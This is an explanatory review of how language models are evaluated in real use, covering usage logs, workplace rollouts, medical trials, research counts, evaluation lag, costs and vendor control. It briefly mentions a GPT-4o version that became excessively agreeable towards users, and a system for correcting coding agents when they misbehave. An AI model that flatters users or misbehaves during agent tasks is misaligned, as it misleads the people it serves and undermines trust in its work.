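Usage logs can cover thousands of interactions without an observer. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) examines an assistant built into the patient records of an academic medical centre. Clinicians could ask it to summarise a patient's history, for example, and then click "thumbs up" or "thumbs down". The logs from September 2025 to April 2026 contain 74,729 interactions, but users rated only 1.6% of them. After removing follow-up questions and incomplete entries, the researchers had 878 rated answers.

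Researchers trained a program to predict, before the assistant answered, whether the user would reject the answer. Using only the question, the program gave a rejected answer a higher risk score than an accepted one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 72% when the inputs also included the user's profession and department and the model that would answer.

In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. Physicians complained of false information and missing details, such as a patient's pacemaker. The nurse practitioners may have needed less detail, or they may have overlooked mistakes. The physicians' ten ratings could also have come from just a few people. Still, the study suggests that an assistant may suit one profession better than another, which a benchmark with a single answer key can't show.

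The program's predictions have limited practical value so far. At its strictest setting, it flagged 25 questions, and users rejected 22 of those answers, but it missed 146 other rejections. At its most lenient setting, it caught 167 of the 168 rejections, but it flagged 97% of all questions.

The ratings also can't show how often users were dissatisfied overall, because users left over 98% of interactions unrated. Residents used the assistant frequently but rarely rated it, while registered nurses gave ratings more often.

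### What AI companies' logs show

AI companies have much larger logs. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises an analysis by researchers from Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. In mid-2025, more than 700 million people used ChatGPT each week, and over 70% of their messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work-related share kept falling until December 2025.

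The work-related share of messages on individual accounts fell from 47% to 30%, but people may not have been using AI less at work. The number of work messages on those accounts would still have risen if total messages grew by more than about 60%. Some people may also have moved their work to company accounts or to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI notes that its published data, which now run to September 2026, leave out both and so probably underrepresent business use.

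Logs from Anthropic's Claude models show that people use the models for a wide range of work. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported more than 3,000 different work tasks, although the ten most common, mostly related to coding, made up 24% of the sampled conversations. Anthropic reported that use had become somewhat more varied by February.

In its June report, Anthropic (2026) classified what people got out of their conversations in the chat app and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks. The most common results were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends. People also delegated the same task differently depending on the product. A typical conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, but only one prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding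 agent.

Logs like these show how people use a model but not whether they benefit, because the logs usually end when the user closes the window. If a doctor asks for a letter, the log usually does not show whether she sent it, rewrote it or threw it away. A long conversation may mean that she got a lot done or that she couldn't get a usable answer. Anthropic publishes a measure of success, but it is based on Claude's judgment of each transcript and does not show whether the letter helped a patient.

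The companies also decide which accounts to include, how to classify conversations and what to publish. Outsiders can use OpenAI's published aggregate figures to check trends, but not to check whether the company classified individual messages correctly. They also cannot link the messages to users' pay or patients' health. Each company sees only the use of its own products, and it has a commercial interest in how popular and useful they appear. The published figures are therefore better evidence of what people ask for than of how much they benefit.

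### Difference-in-differences

To estimate a benefit, researchers need outcomes for people with and without the model. A common method is difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Suppose one clinic introduces an AI scribe and another does not:

| Minutes a day spent writing notes | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with the scribe | 100 | 80 | −20 |
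| Clinic without it | 80 | 72 | −8 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −12 |

The researcher can estimate that the scribe saves 12 minutes a day by subtracting the second clinic's saving of eight minutes from the first clinic's saving of 20. The second clinic saved time without a scribe, perhaps because both clinics had simplified their forms. The scribe would seem to save 20 minutes if she looked only at the first clinic, and to add eight if she looked only at the figures after its introduction.

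This estimate depends on the parallel-trends assumption that the first clinic would also have saved eight minutes without the scribe. The clinics do not have to start at the same level. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved in parallel before the scribe was introduced, but this can't prove that they would have continued to. If the first clinic hired a secretary in the same month, the secretary may account for some of the 12 minutes.

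The estimate also depends on whether we compare the changes in minutes or in percentages. The second clinic's time fell by 10%. If the first clinic's time would have fallen by the same percentage without the scribe, it would have reached 90 minutes, and the scribe saved only ten minutes.

In a staggered rollout, groups get access at different times, and those still waiting are the comparison group. Groups that already have the tool are a risky comparison, because its effect on them may still be growing. Suppose the scribe saves a late clinic five minutes in its first month, while an early clinic's saving grows from five minutes to ten. Both clinics improved by five minutes that month, so comparing their improvements would wrongly suggest that the scribe had no effect.

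### A rollout in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; final version 2025) used this method to study 5,172 human customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gradually introduced an assistant built on GPT-3. It suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the agents could edit or ignore.

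The main outcome was the number of problems an agent solved per hour. The size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison:

| Comparison | Problems solved per hour | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the assistant and agents who never got it | 2.5 and 1.7 | 47% |
| Agents who got it, after and before | 2.5 and 2.0 | 25% |
| Difference-in-differences, adjusted for experience | 0.30 more than a base of 1.97 | 15% |

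The 47% is too high because the agents who got the assistant were already better than the others. The 25% includes improvement that would have come with practice. Agents without the assistant typically improved from solving about 1.8 problems per hour to 2.5 in their first eight to ten months. Those who had it from the start reached 2.5 after two months.

New and less skilled agents gained the most. Agents in their first month solved 0.7 more problems per hour, while those with more than a year's experience showed no gain. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth did not clearly solve more problems, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Output rose steadily in the low, middle and high skill groups, which counts against the explanation that some of the weakest agents might have improved anyway after a bad month.

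The main weakness of the result is that managers chose who got the assistant and when. If they picked agents who were about to improve, the study overstates the benefit. But the timing also depended on a limited budget and the availability of two trainers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis using the date when an agent's team first got access instead of the agent's own date. The estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55 problems per hour. The way managers chose agents within teams therefore probably doesn't explain the gain, though the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

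The company had also run a small randomised pilot with about 50 agents. The results were similar, but the researchers had no data on the control group and had to use all the other agents without access as the comparison. Some subcontractors did not consistently record whether problems had been solved, so the main result covers only some of the agents.

It is also unclear how far the findings apply to other companies. At the software company, strong and weak agents followed the suggestions about equally often. In a field experiment at Alibaba, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), the weakest fifth of agents followed 39% of the suggestions and the strongest fifth followed 18%.

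### Pay and hours in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) looked for effects across whole occupations. Their paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, is a revised version of their *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. In late 2024 they surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, such as software development, accounting and teaching. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

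Workers who used chatbots earned more than similar workers who did not, by about 9% if their employer encouraged chatbot use and 4% if not, but the records show that both gaps existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A difference-in-differences analysis found no effect on pay or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 2%. Even workers who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day had no detectable gain in pay.

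Comparing users with non-users can't detect effects that both groups share. If chatbots lowered everyone's pay in an occupation by 3%, the difference between the two groups would still be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard think such effects were small, because the 11 occupations kept a stable share of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their pay.

The study also examined a decline in jobs for young workers in several of the occupations. Across the occupations studied, the share of early-career workers fell by about 0.6 percentage points. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, and the data rule out an effect of more than a third of a point at those workplaces. Chatbot adoption could therefore explain at most about 0.14 points of the decline (0.43 × 0.33). The comparison would miss companies that stopped hiring because they expected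 to use AI later.

These results do not contradict the gains in customer support. If a chatbot makes someone 15% more productive in a fifth of her work, her total output rises by about 3%. If half of that gain reaches her pay, she earns 1.5% more, an increase the Danish study can't rule out. Her pay may not rise at all if her employer keeps the gain. Humlum and Vestergaard had no financial data on companies after 2022, so they could not test whether output or profits had increased.

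Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues of companies in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. It found that many had adopted generative AI but saw little effect on employment or on productivity measured by revenue. A company may see little overall effect if only one department benefits, or if training and checking use up much of the time saved.

Survey answers about use are more reliable than answers about benefit, because people can misjudge the time they save, as the developers METR studied did. Survey results also depend on who responds. Anthropic surveyed 9,700 Claude users, excluding infrequent ones, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees. In Denmark, only about a fifth of the people invited took part, but the researchers could use the official records to check that respondents resembled the rest of the workforce.

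### Causes without random assignment

A common objection is that observation can reveal correlations but not causes. With data from 2024 alone, a researcher might have concluded from the Danish pay gap that chatbots raise pay by 9%, but records from earlier years showed that this was wrong.

A comparison group is more credible if the researcher knows why some people got the model later and the reason has little to do with how they would have performed. A shortage of training sessions can meet this standard, but a worker's lack of enthusiasm usually does not. On this basis, the customer-support study gives fairly good evidence of a causal effect, while the companies' usage logs give almost none.

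Accidents can also create useful comparisons. During outages of the customer-support assistant, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than before they had it, mainly if they had followed its suggestions closely. They had apparently learned from it, though outages were rare and the estimates are imprecise.

Observation is better than a trial at finding effects that nobody planned to measure. In Denmark, 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot said that chatbots had created new work for them, mostly because of their students' use. A trial that gave chatbots to some teachers would have treated the others as unaffected. Workers also start using AI on their own. About 41% had used chatbots at work even though their employer offered no encouragement, chatbot or training. In a trial at such a workplace, many people in the control group might already be using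 AI without the researchers knowing.

Observing real use can also reveal rare harms that a trial may miss. If a model causes serious harm once in 10,000 uses, a trial with 5,000 uses has a 39% chance of including at least one case. A million uses would produce about 100 cases. Artsi and colleagues report that the World Health Organization recommends continuous monitoring and incident reporting for medical AI. But people have to notice the harm and report it. If they reported only 1.6% of cases, which is the share of answers that were rated in the hospital study, those 100 cases would lead to one or two reports.

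## How rare is field evidence?

Field evidence such as the Kenyan trial or the customer-support study makes up a small part of research on language models. Reviewers have estimated this share by collecting hundreds or thousands of publications and counting those with a certain property, such as data from real patients. Their estimates range from 0.4% to 32%, mostly because they counted different properties in different sets of publications.

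Most of the counts come from medicine. Of 519 studies of language models in healthcare published between January 2022 and February 2024, only 5% used data from real patient care. The rest relied on material such as exam questions and written cases. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues later reviewed 4,609 clinical studies. *Accountability for large language models in health care* (Mourão and Juliasse, 2026) cites the results of that review as a sign that there is too little evidence to give models broad authority over care. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) used a program to search the PubMed database and classify 11,628 records. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues, 2026) each review studies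 in a single specialty.

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 355 papers on how to build and maintain agents. It counts contributions instead of papers. A contribution can be a method, a benchmark or a finding, and one paper may make several.

| Area | Period | Denominator | Property counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Jan 2022–Feb 2024 | 519 studies | Real patient data | 5% |
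| Clinical medicine | Jan 2022–Sept 2025 | 4,609 peer-reviewed studies | Real patient data | 1,048 (22.7%) |
| Clinical medicine | Same | Same | Real patient data in a prospective randomised trial | 19 (0.4%) |
| Medicine, PubMed | Jan 2023–June 2026 | 11,628 records, including reviews and commentaries | Randomised, controlled or prospective design | 296 (2.5%) |
| Medicine, PubMed | Same | Same | Randomised controlled trial | 84 (0.7%) |
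| Ophthalmology | 2023–Nov 2024 | 187 studies | Real patient data | 45 (24.1%) |
| Ophthalmology | Same | Same | Tested in a real clinical setting | 4 (2.1%) |
| Infectious disease | 2023–Sept 2025 | 31 studies | Real clinical data | 10 (32%) |
| Infectious disease | Same | Same | Prospective design | 5 (16%) |
| Agent software | 2023–2026 | 570 contributions in 355 papers | Evidence from real engineering work, production use, long observation or replication | 37 (6.5%) or 39 (6.8%) |

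### Real data, real clinics and experiments

The share of studies with real patient data appears to rise from 5% in the table's first row to 23% in the second, but the table can't show a trend because the reviewers chose their studies by different rules. Some of the rise may be genuine, since the second set runs 19 months longer. Of the 519 healthcare studies, 44.5% tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing-exam questions. Gorenshtein and colleagues, who report the highest share of real data, excluded both purely educational uses and fictional cases with no link to a real clinical scenario. Such studies would have lowered the share.

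Some publications are also too vague to classify. In ophthalmology, 45 studies used real patient data, but another 48 did not give enough detail to tell whether they did. The share using real patient data is therefore between 24% and 50%.

A study can use real data without being a field study. Zhang and colleagues found at least 45 studies with real data but only four that tested a model in a working clinic. Prospective studies, which researchers plan before they collect the data, don't always test real use either. A researcher can give a model the details of each new patient and grade its advice afterwards, while the doctors treat the patients without using the model. Such tests can also be tiny, like one in the infectious-disease review that covered seven real patients.

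Deployment, in turn, is not an experiment, since a clinic that introduces a model for all its patients at once has no comparison group.

Not every randomised trial takes place in the field. Bin Tareaf and colleagues classified studies by design, not by setting. The first GPT-4 trial used written cases, but it meets their definition of a randomised trial just as a trial in a clinic would. Their 84 randomised trials therefore probably include many experimental simulations.

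This helps to explain why they found 84 randomised trials, while Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, who required real patient data, found 19. Another reason is that the PubMed count runs nine months longer. The number of new records grew by about 27% per quarter, so roughly half of the 11,628 records appeared in those nine months. The 19 trials are probably the closest the table comes to a count of field experiments in medicine, but that count stops in September 2025, so it leaves out the trials in Kenyan clinics and western Chinese hospitals, whose results came out in 2026.

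The 19 trials make up 0.4% of all the studies in the review and 1.8% of those with real patient data. Both figures are correct, but quoting only the first makes the evidence look scarcer.

Reviews that look for something less demanding than field use find it in a larger share of studies. *Large Language Models Across the Clinical Trial Lifecycle* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 studies of models that help to run clinical trials, for example by finding participants. In 25 of the studies (35%), people evaluated the model. But people can rate an output without using it, so this figure doesn't show how many of the models had been used in an actual trial.

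### Evidence levels in agent engineering

Ge and colleagues graded each contribution by the strongest setting in which researchers had evaluated it. The numbers for the two lowest levels follow from their published totals.

| Level | Strongest evidence | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | None, only a concept or proposal | 53 |
| E1 | A worked example or an anecdote | 16 |
| E2 | A benchmark, controlled experiment, simulation, old data or formal proof | 464 |
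| E3 | Real engineering work on an actual system, or practitioners' accounts of such work | 14 |
| E4 | Use in production, observation over time, or independent replication | 23 |

The strict count includes the 37 contributions in the top two levels. The broader count of 39 adds two contributions from a study of 221 online posts and 14 interviews about agents that operate apps and websites. Ge and colleagues left these two at E2 because the posts and interviews mix real failures with people's expectations of future systems.

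Counting papers instead of contributions would have given nearly the same result, since the 39 contributions come from 23 of the 355 papers, or 6.5%. The choice matters more in smaller groups. Nine of the 54 contributions on maintenance reached E4, a much higher share than average, but three of those nine belong to a single security system and rely on the same deployment.

The top two levels also include evidence that is not from the field in the usual sense. An independent replication counts as E4 even if it takes place in a laboratory. Interviews in which 17 developers described how they supervise agents count as E3, although the researchers did not watch the developers work. But real data alone was not enough for a high grade. One team tested its method on 21 cases from nine months of industrial logs, and the contribution was still graded E2.

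A few of the 37 are true field experiments. One is a 15-day A/B test that compared results in live use with and without Wink, a system that corrects coding agents when they misbehave. The researchers measured whether the agent stopped the particular misbehaviour and made progress over the next 15 steps, but not whether it finished the whole task correctly.

The survey covers how people build agents, so it does not include the METR and Copilot trials, which studied what happens when developers use AI to write other software. Other reviews cover studies of that kind. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Requirements Engineering (RE)* (Zadenoori, Dąbrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 74 studies from 2023 and 2024 on models that help people gather and check software requirements.

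Field evidence is scarce for models that draw the diagrams engineers use to plan a system. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (2026) found that many evaluations used textbook exercises, students' work or laboratory settings, and it cited only three that used industrial requirements. Real requirements are often incomplete, ambiguous and spread across several documents, so a model that does well on a textbook exercise may struggle with them. All the studies tested models at a single point in time, and none followed a team through a project.

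### More trials, same share

The number of trials of language models in medicine has grown quickly, but their share of publications has barely changed. Bin Tareaf and colleagues count studies with a randomised, controlled or prospective design as "trial-grade". In the first quarter of 2023, PubMed gained 52 records on language models in medicine, of which one (1.9%) was trial-grade. In the second quarter of 2026, it gained 2,346, of which about 59 (2.5%) were trial-grade. The share peaked at 3.3% in mid-2025.

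The share of trial-grade studies will rise only if they grow faster in number than other studies. If the total keeps growing by 27% per quarter, the number of trial-grade studies would have to grow by about 39% per quarter to double their share in two years. That is unlikely, because a vignette test takes far less time and money than a trial.

The denominator also includes reviews and commentaries, which cannot be trials. If these made up 40% of the records, for example, excluding them would raise the trial-grade share from 2.5% to 4.2%.

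For a hospital that wants to know whether a model helps, the number of trials matters more than their share of all studies, because new vignette tests do not make existing trials less informative. The share is a better measure of how researchers divide their effort, most of which still goes into other kinds of work.

However, the growing number of trials is spread thinly across topics. Bin Tareaf and colleagues divided the records into 14 areas, such as diagnosis and clinical decision support. Studies of medical agents grew fastest, but only 7 of 678 were trial-grade. In the smallest area, models that summarise medical conversations, 5 of 54 studies were trial-grade. A hospital that wants to let an agent act on its own in a clinic therefore has very little rigorous evidence to consult, and the few trial-grade studies may not cover its patients or tasks.

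### What the counts miss

Reviewers can count only the studies they find, and companies don't have to publish their experiments. A company may learn a great deal by comparing two versions of an assistant among its own users, yet never publish the results. So people have done more field testing than the literature shows, but an outside hospital can't use results it can't see. If companies publish mainly their successes, the available results will also be too favourable.

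Publication requirements can exclude even papers that anyone can read. Ge and colleagues found 1,514 eligible studies but limited their main analysis to the 355 with evidence of publication or acceptance. Another 1,043 were preprints, which researchers post online before or without formal review. The team used companies' engineering reports only as background.

Counts of published trials also miss those still running. In November 2024, *Large language models in medicine* (Omar, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2024) identified 27 clinical trials of language models, of which 5 had published results and 22 were ongoing. Some of the 22 may never publish results, but the number of published trials lags behind the amount of field research under way.

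Reviews can also miss studies because of their search terms. *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows* searched for publications that contained both a phrase such as "deployment" or "routine practice" and one of four labels, such as "observational study" or "clinical study". The four labels did not include "randomised trial", so the main search could have missed a paper that used only that label, although the reviewers also checked reference lists and similar articles.

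Reviews can miss studies that are not in English. Gorenshtein and colleagues excluded them, along with preprints. Zhang and colleagues set no language limits, but only 24 of their 187 studies tested a model in a language other than English, and 14 of those used Chinese. Even a complete count might therefore contain little evidence for a clinic that works in Swahili or Polish.

Counts by region can also mislead. The PubMed count includes 43 records from sub-Saharan Africa, none of them trial-grade, even though one of the largest clinic trials took place in Kenya. The program assigned records to regions by author affiliation, not by where patients lived, so it may have assigned the trial to another region. The trial may also have appeared too late for the count, or the program may have misclassified it.

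The table covers only medicine and the building of agents, so it leaves out some of the most informative field studies, such as those of the customer support rollout and Danish workers' pay. Its percentages therefore don't reliably show how much field evidence exists for office work, education or law.

In medicine, though, only very large gaps would change the overall picture. If the PubMed search had missed as many trial-grade studies as it found, adding the missing 296 would raise their share from 2.5% to only 5%, and some of those would still be trials with written cases.

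## Why are field studies few and late?

A benchmark run needs little more than access to a model, while a field trial also needs a workplace, staff, participants and permission. It is less clear which of these requirements delays the most studies. Researchers have measured how old the tested models are and what some studies cost, but claims about liability and incentives are based mostly on argument and single cases.

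### How old are the models in published studies?

Bin Tareaf and colleagues classified 11,628 PubMed records on language models in healthcare and measured evaluation lag, the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it. The mean lag rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. The median lag was 21 months for randomised trials and 3 months for preprints.

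To calculate the lag, a program searched each title and abstract for model names and grouped the names into families, such as GPT-4. For each family, it looked up the latest release available when the study appeared. It then counted from the newest of these releases:

lag = quarter of publication − quarter of the latest release in any family named

Only 5,775 records have a lag, because many abstracts don't include a model's name. In the Kenyan clinic trial, for example, GPT-4o appears only in the body of the article, so its lag could not be calculated with this method.

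Some of the rise in lag was unavoidable. ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023, so papers about it could not have a long lag. Once a developer stops updating a model family, the lag of new papers about it grows by three months every quarter. If researchers had kept studying the same mix of families as in 2023, the mean lag would have reached almost 33 months. They moved to newer models, but not fast enough to keep the lag constant.

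After adjusting for publication date, Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the median trial tested a model about 14 months older than ordinary studies did. When they compared means instead, the gap was under five months and could have been due to chance.

Among studies of model families still receiving releases, trials were no further behind than other designs (a difference of 0.02 quarters, 95% confidence interval −0.50 to 0.55). However, 62% of the trials tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials lag behind mainly because of the models researchers choose, not because trials take so long.

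That conclusion is too strong. The comparison includes only 22 trials, as the researchers acknowledge, and it measures the lag from the latest release in the model's family instead of from the release of the version tested. Suppose a team tests a model from January 2024 and publishes in January 2026, and the developer released another model in the same family in October 2025. The lag is then one quarter, although the tested version is two years old. Any study of a frequently updated family will have a short lag, however slowly the researchers worked.

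A slow study can also begin with a current model and be published after that model is discontinued. The analysis counts a family as discontinued if its last release came before 2024. A team that began a trial with GPT-3.5 in mid-2023, when millions of people used it, and published in 2025 would therefore be counted as testing a discontinued family. The 62% may also be too high because the program apparently puts abstracts that say only "ChatGPT" in the same family as GPT-3.5, but ChatGPT has since run on many newer models.

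### From protocol to publication

PATH (2025) announced the Kenyan trial on 11 March 2025 and expected results by the end of the year. Its chief AI officer, Bilal Mateen, hoped to dispel "the myth that good quality science can't match the pace of innovation". The work in the clinics was fast. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled patients from 22 April to 16 July and followed each one for two weeks. But the article did not appear until 26 June 2026, almost eleven months after the last follow-up was due.

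Korom and colleagues posted their earlier study of the same clinics online in July 2025, three months after it ended. Posting a preprint can remove much of the delay, although readers see the results before reviewers have checked them.

The Kenyan team started with more than most teams have, because Penda Health had already built the tool and put it into its clinics. Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) is a programme in which three foundations fund evaluations of AI tools in low- and middle-income countries. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) gives an idea of how long a new trial takes.

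| Stage | Months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Application to first decision | 2–3 | EVAH's 2026 call |
| Final checks and contract | 3 | Assumed |
| Preparation, enrolment and follow-up | 12–24 | EVAH's term for impact evaluations |
| Analysis and publication | 3–11 | The two Kenyan studies |
| Total | 20–41 | |

The upper total may be too high, because a team may finish some of the analysis within the grant period. If the team chooses a new model when the grant begins, the model will be 15 to 35 months old at publication. Slow work alone could therefore explain the median of 21 months. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that a new model family replaces the old one every six to nine months, so the results would be roughly two to six families behind.

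### Access to a workplace

In their guidelines, Stol and Fitzgerald write that field studies depend on good access to people and documents, which is particularly hard to get in companies. They advise finding an internal "champion" or maintaining good relationships. Field experiments also require a large investment in design and data collection. The guidelines offer advice from experienced researchers and don't include a count of studies that failed for lack of access.

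A field experiment requires more from an organisation than a visit does. Managers have to give the tool to only some of their staff, and somebody has to connect the model to the software the staff already use. Both were unusually easy at Penda in Kenya. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* explains that Penda had a custom-built record system that included AI Consult, so the researchers could switch the tool on for some officers and off for others. Penda staff were also among the trial's authors. A hospital that rents its record system would probably also need the supplier's help.

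Grants do not always pay for this groundwork. EVAH expects applicants to already have partnerships with clinics and a tool that is ready to use. A research group without partnerships has to build them with other money, or work with an organisation already keen on the tool.

Laboratories can share some of the preparation. *Pairit* (2026) describes a platform for live experiments on people working with AI. It lets one laboratory send another its complete setup as a link. The second laboratory still has to obtain ethics approval, recruit participants and pay for access to a model. Software also can't solve METR's problem with developers who refused to work without AI.

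### What field studies cost

Model access for a laboratory study can cost less than $2,000. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changing a company, reports spending $1,202 on access to ten models over two days. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports a cost of $1,950 for 51,906 trials with 25 models. Neither figure includes the researchers' pay.

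Field studies have much larger budgets. EVAH offers up to $1 million for a study of early use lasting 3 to 12 months, and up to $3 million for a study of health outcomes lasting 12 to 24 months. In the United States, UNCG's *PCORI Meeting Notes April 6* (2026) lists funding bands of up to $5 million and $5–12 million for studies of care in ordinary conditions. PCORI funds research comparing treatments of all kinds, so these bands are not specific to AI. Its largest awards begin with an 18-month feasibility phase, long enough for two or three new model families to appear.

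These amounts are funding limits rather than actual study costs, but they show how few large trials the available money could support. According to Wellcome, the foundations behind EVAH have committed a total of $60 million, enough for 20 studies at the maximum amount.

The model accounts for almost none of this cost, so cheaper models will not make such a trial much cheaper. In the Kenyan trial, the model cost an average of 4 cents per patient, or about $190 for all 4,693 patients in the group with the tool. The expensive part was presumably people's time. Research assistants screened 17,626 patients, obtained written consent from about 9,700 and phoned them twice, which makes more than 19,000 calls even if everybody answered at the first attempt. Physicians then reviewed the reported treatment failures and thousands of notes and alerts.

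A study that uses existing records costs a small fraction of what a trial does. NIHCM's *Ambient AI Documentation and Billing Intensity*, a one-year study with a $55,000 grant, combines insurance claims with a survey of physicians to examine whether AI scribes lead hospitals to bill for more intensive care. Such studies lack random assignment, however, and claims show what a hospital billed for, not whether the patient recovered.

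### Ten obstacles, consent and liability

Zhang and colleagues found only four studies in working eye clinics, and they list ten obstacles to using and evaluating language models there. Four concern the model, which may lack specialist knowledge or the ability to read images, invent facts, treat some groups of patients worse than others, or give advice that nobody can trace to a source. Two concern its users, since clinicians and patients may distrust the model or find it so awkward that it slows them down. Three are legal: data privacy, gaps in regulation and unclear liability. The tenth is a lack of clinical validation, which is partly circular because researchers would validate a model through a field study.

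Zhang and colleagues compiled the list from earlier articles and illustrated each obstacle with an example, such as a doctor who pastes private information into a chatbot that stores it for training. The list indicates what experts worry about but not which obstacle stops the most studies, and it leaves out time and money.

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues took a lot of legal and ethical work. It needed approval from an ethics committee, two counties and a national science commission. Clinical officers and patients had to consent in writing, with guardians signing for children. The researchers had to report serious adverse events within 48 hours, and an independent board could recommend stopping the trial. Still, the first patient enrolled six weeks after PATH's announcement, so the approvals did not cause a long delay at that point.

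Consent requirements also affect who takes part. The trial excluded patients who needed emergency care and those whose mental state prevented them from consenting. There are good reasons for these exclusions, but the results do not cover some of the patients for whom a wrong decision would be most dangerous. Officers could also decline, which led to most of the departures from the trial's plan.

Privacy rules have changed what researchers could study. At Getinge, they prevented researchers from giving GPT-4o the company's real figures. The Kenyan team removed names and identity numbers before any text reached the model. A hospital can keep its records in the building by running an open model on its own computers, but Zhang and colleagues point out that open models still perform somewhat worse than the best commercial ones.

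The evidence on liability is weaker. Artsi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the clinician, the hospital or the developer is responsible when a model's advice harms a patient. They add that American and European law may treat a tool that suggests diagnoses as a medical device without offering a clear route to approval. In Kenya, the regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so the trial didn't need the regulator's permission. Legal uncertainty could easily lead a hospital's lawyers to refuse a study, but there seem to be no published counts of such refusals.

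Researchers can avoid part of the risk by testing the model on real patients without showing doctors its advice, but then they don't learn whether doctors would follow it.

### When the model changes during a study

Unlike a drug, a language model may change during a trial. Providers update models and their settings without notice, as *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) points out. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* describes a version of GPT-4o that became far too agreeable towards users on the ChatGPT website, but not through the interface that other companies' software uses. Two hospitals using "GPT-4o" in the same week, one through the website and the other through such software, could therefore have received different advice.

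A randomised comparison remains valid after an update, because the control group doesn't use the model, but the result becomes an average over two versions. If one version reduces errors by 10%, its replacement reduces them by 30% and each is in use for half of the trial, the trial will show a reduction of about 20%, which is wrong for both. An update is a bigger problem for a study that only compares staff before and after they get the tool, because gains from a better model can be mistaken for staff learning to use it.

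Agweyu and colleagues report that their Kenyan trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but they began enrolling patients in April. Either the release date is wrong or the officers who saw the first patients used a different version.

Better reporting would at least reveal such changes. Using a program that read only titles and abstracts, Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the randomised trials that named a model also specified its version, compared with 83% of studies that compared models. They conclude that half of the randomised evidence cannot be traced to a particular version, but trial reports often give the version in the methods section, as the Kenyan one does.

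One can also ask for too much uniformity. In *Authors' Reply*, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) accept a critic's objection that "GPT-4" can mean several versions, but point out that treatments in health research are rarely identical across studies either.

Researchers can often request a dated version of a model and use it throughout a study, as long as the provider still offers it. They can also plan for updates. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes adaptive platform trials, in which one protocol covers several interventions. Researchers add new versions of a model as new groups and remove old versions under rules fixed in advance. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* goes further and argues for systems that keep learning from patients' results during the trial.

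These designs keep a trial current, but they need more patients. If 9,000 patients are split evenly between one model and no model, each group has 4,500. Adding a second model reduces each group to 3,000. The Kenyan trial already had far fewer than the 100,000 patients it would have needed to detect modest effects on hospital admissions and deaths.

### What vendors control

AI companies decide which usage data to publish, so outsiders often have to collect their own. Even then, they depend on the provider's prices, terms and model versions. *Pairit* warns that a laboratory trying to repeat a published study may be unable to get the model version the original study used.

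A hospital can depend less on the vendor by paying for the study itself. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report that the University of Wisconsin's hospitals and the US National Institutes of Health funded their trial of an AI scribe. The hospitals bought all the licences, and the software company contributed no money. That protects the study from the company's influence as a sponsor, but the company still controls when the software changes. Cases like these show that vendors can obstruct field research, but not how often they do.

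### Incentives for researchers, developers and buyers

A researcher can finish several benchmark papers in the time one trial takes. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* observes that models "are easier to recruit and schedule than people". Benchmark results are also easier to compare because every model answers the same questions, while clinic trials may measure different outcomes, such as treatment failures in one and the minutes doctors spend on notes in another.

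*NLG Evaluation* (2026) finds very little research on whether programs that generate text improve results in real use. Its authors hope for much more by 2036 but expect that most evaluations will still use simpler and cheaper methods.

Journals don't necessarily dislike trials. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 5.7% of the records in leading general medical journals had a randomised, controlled or prospective design, compared with 3.4% in other clinical and biomedical journals. They found none in computer science venues, though PubMed covers those only partly. A medical researcher may therefore gain much more from a trial than a computer scientist, who publishes elsewhere. But these are shares of published papers, so they can't show whether editors prefer trials or receive more of them.

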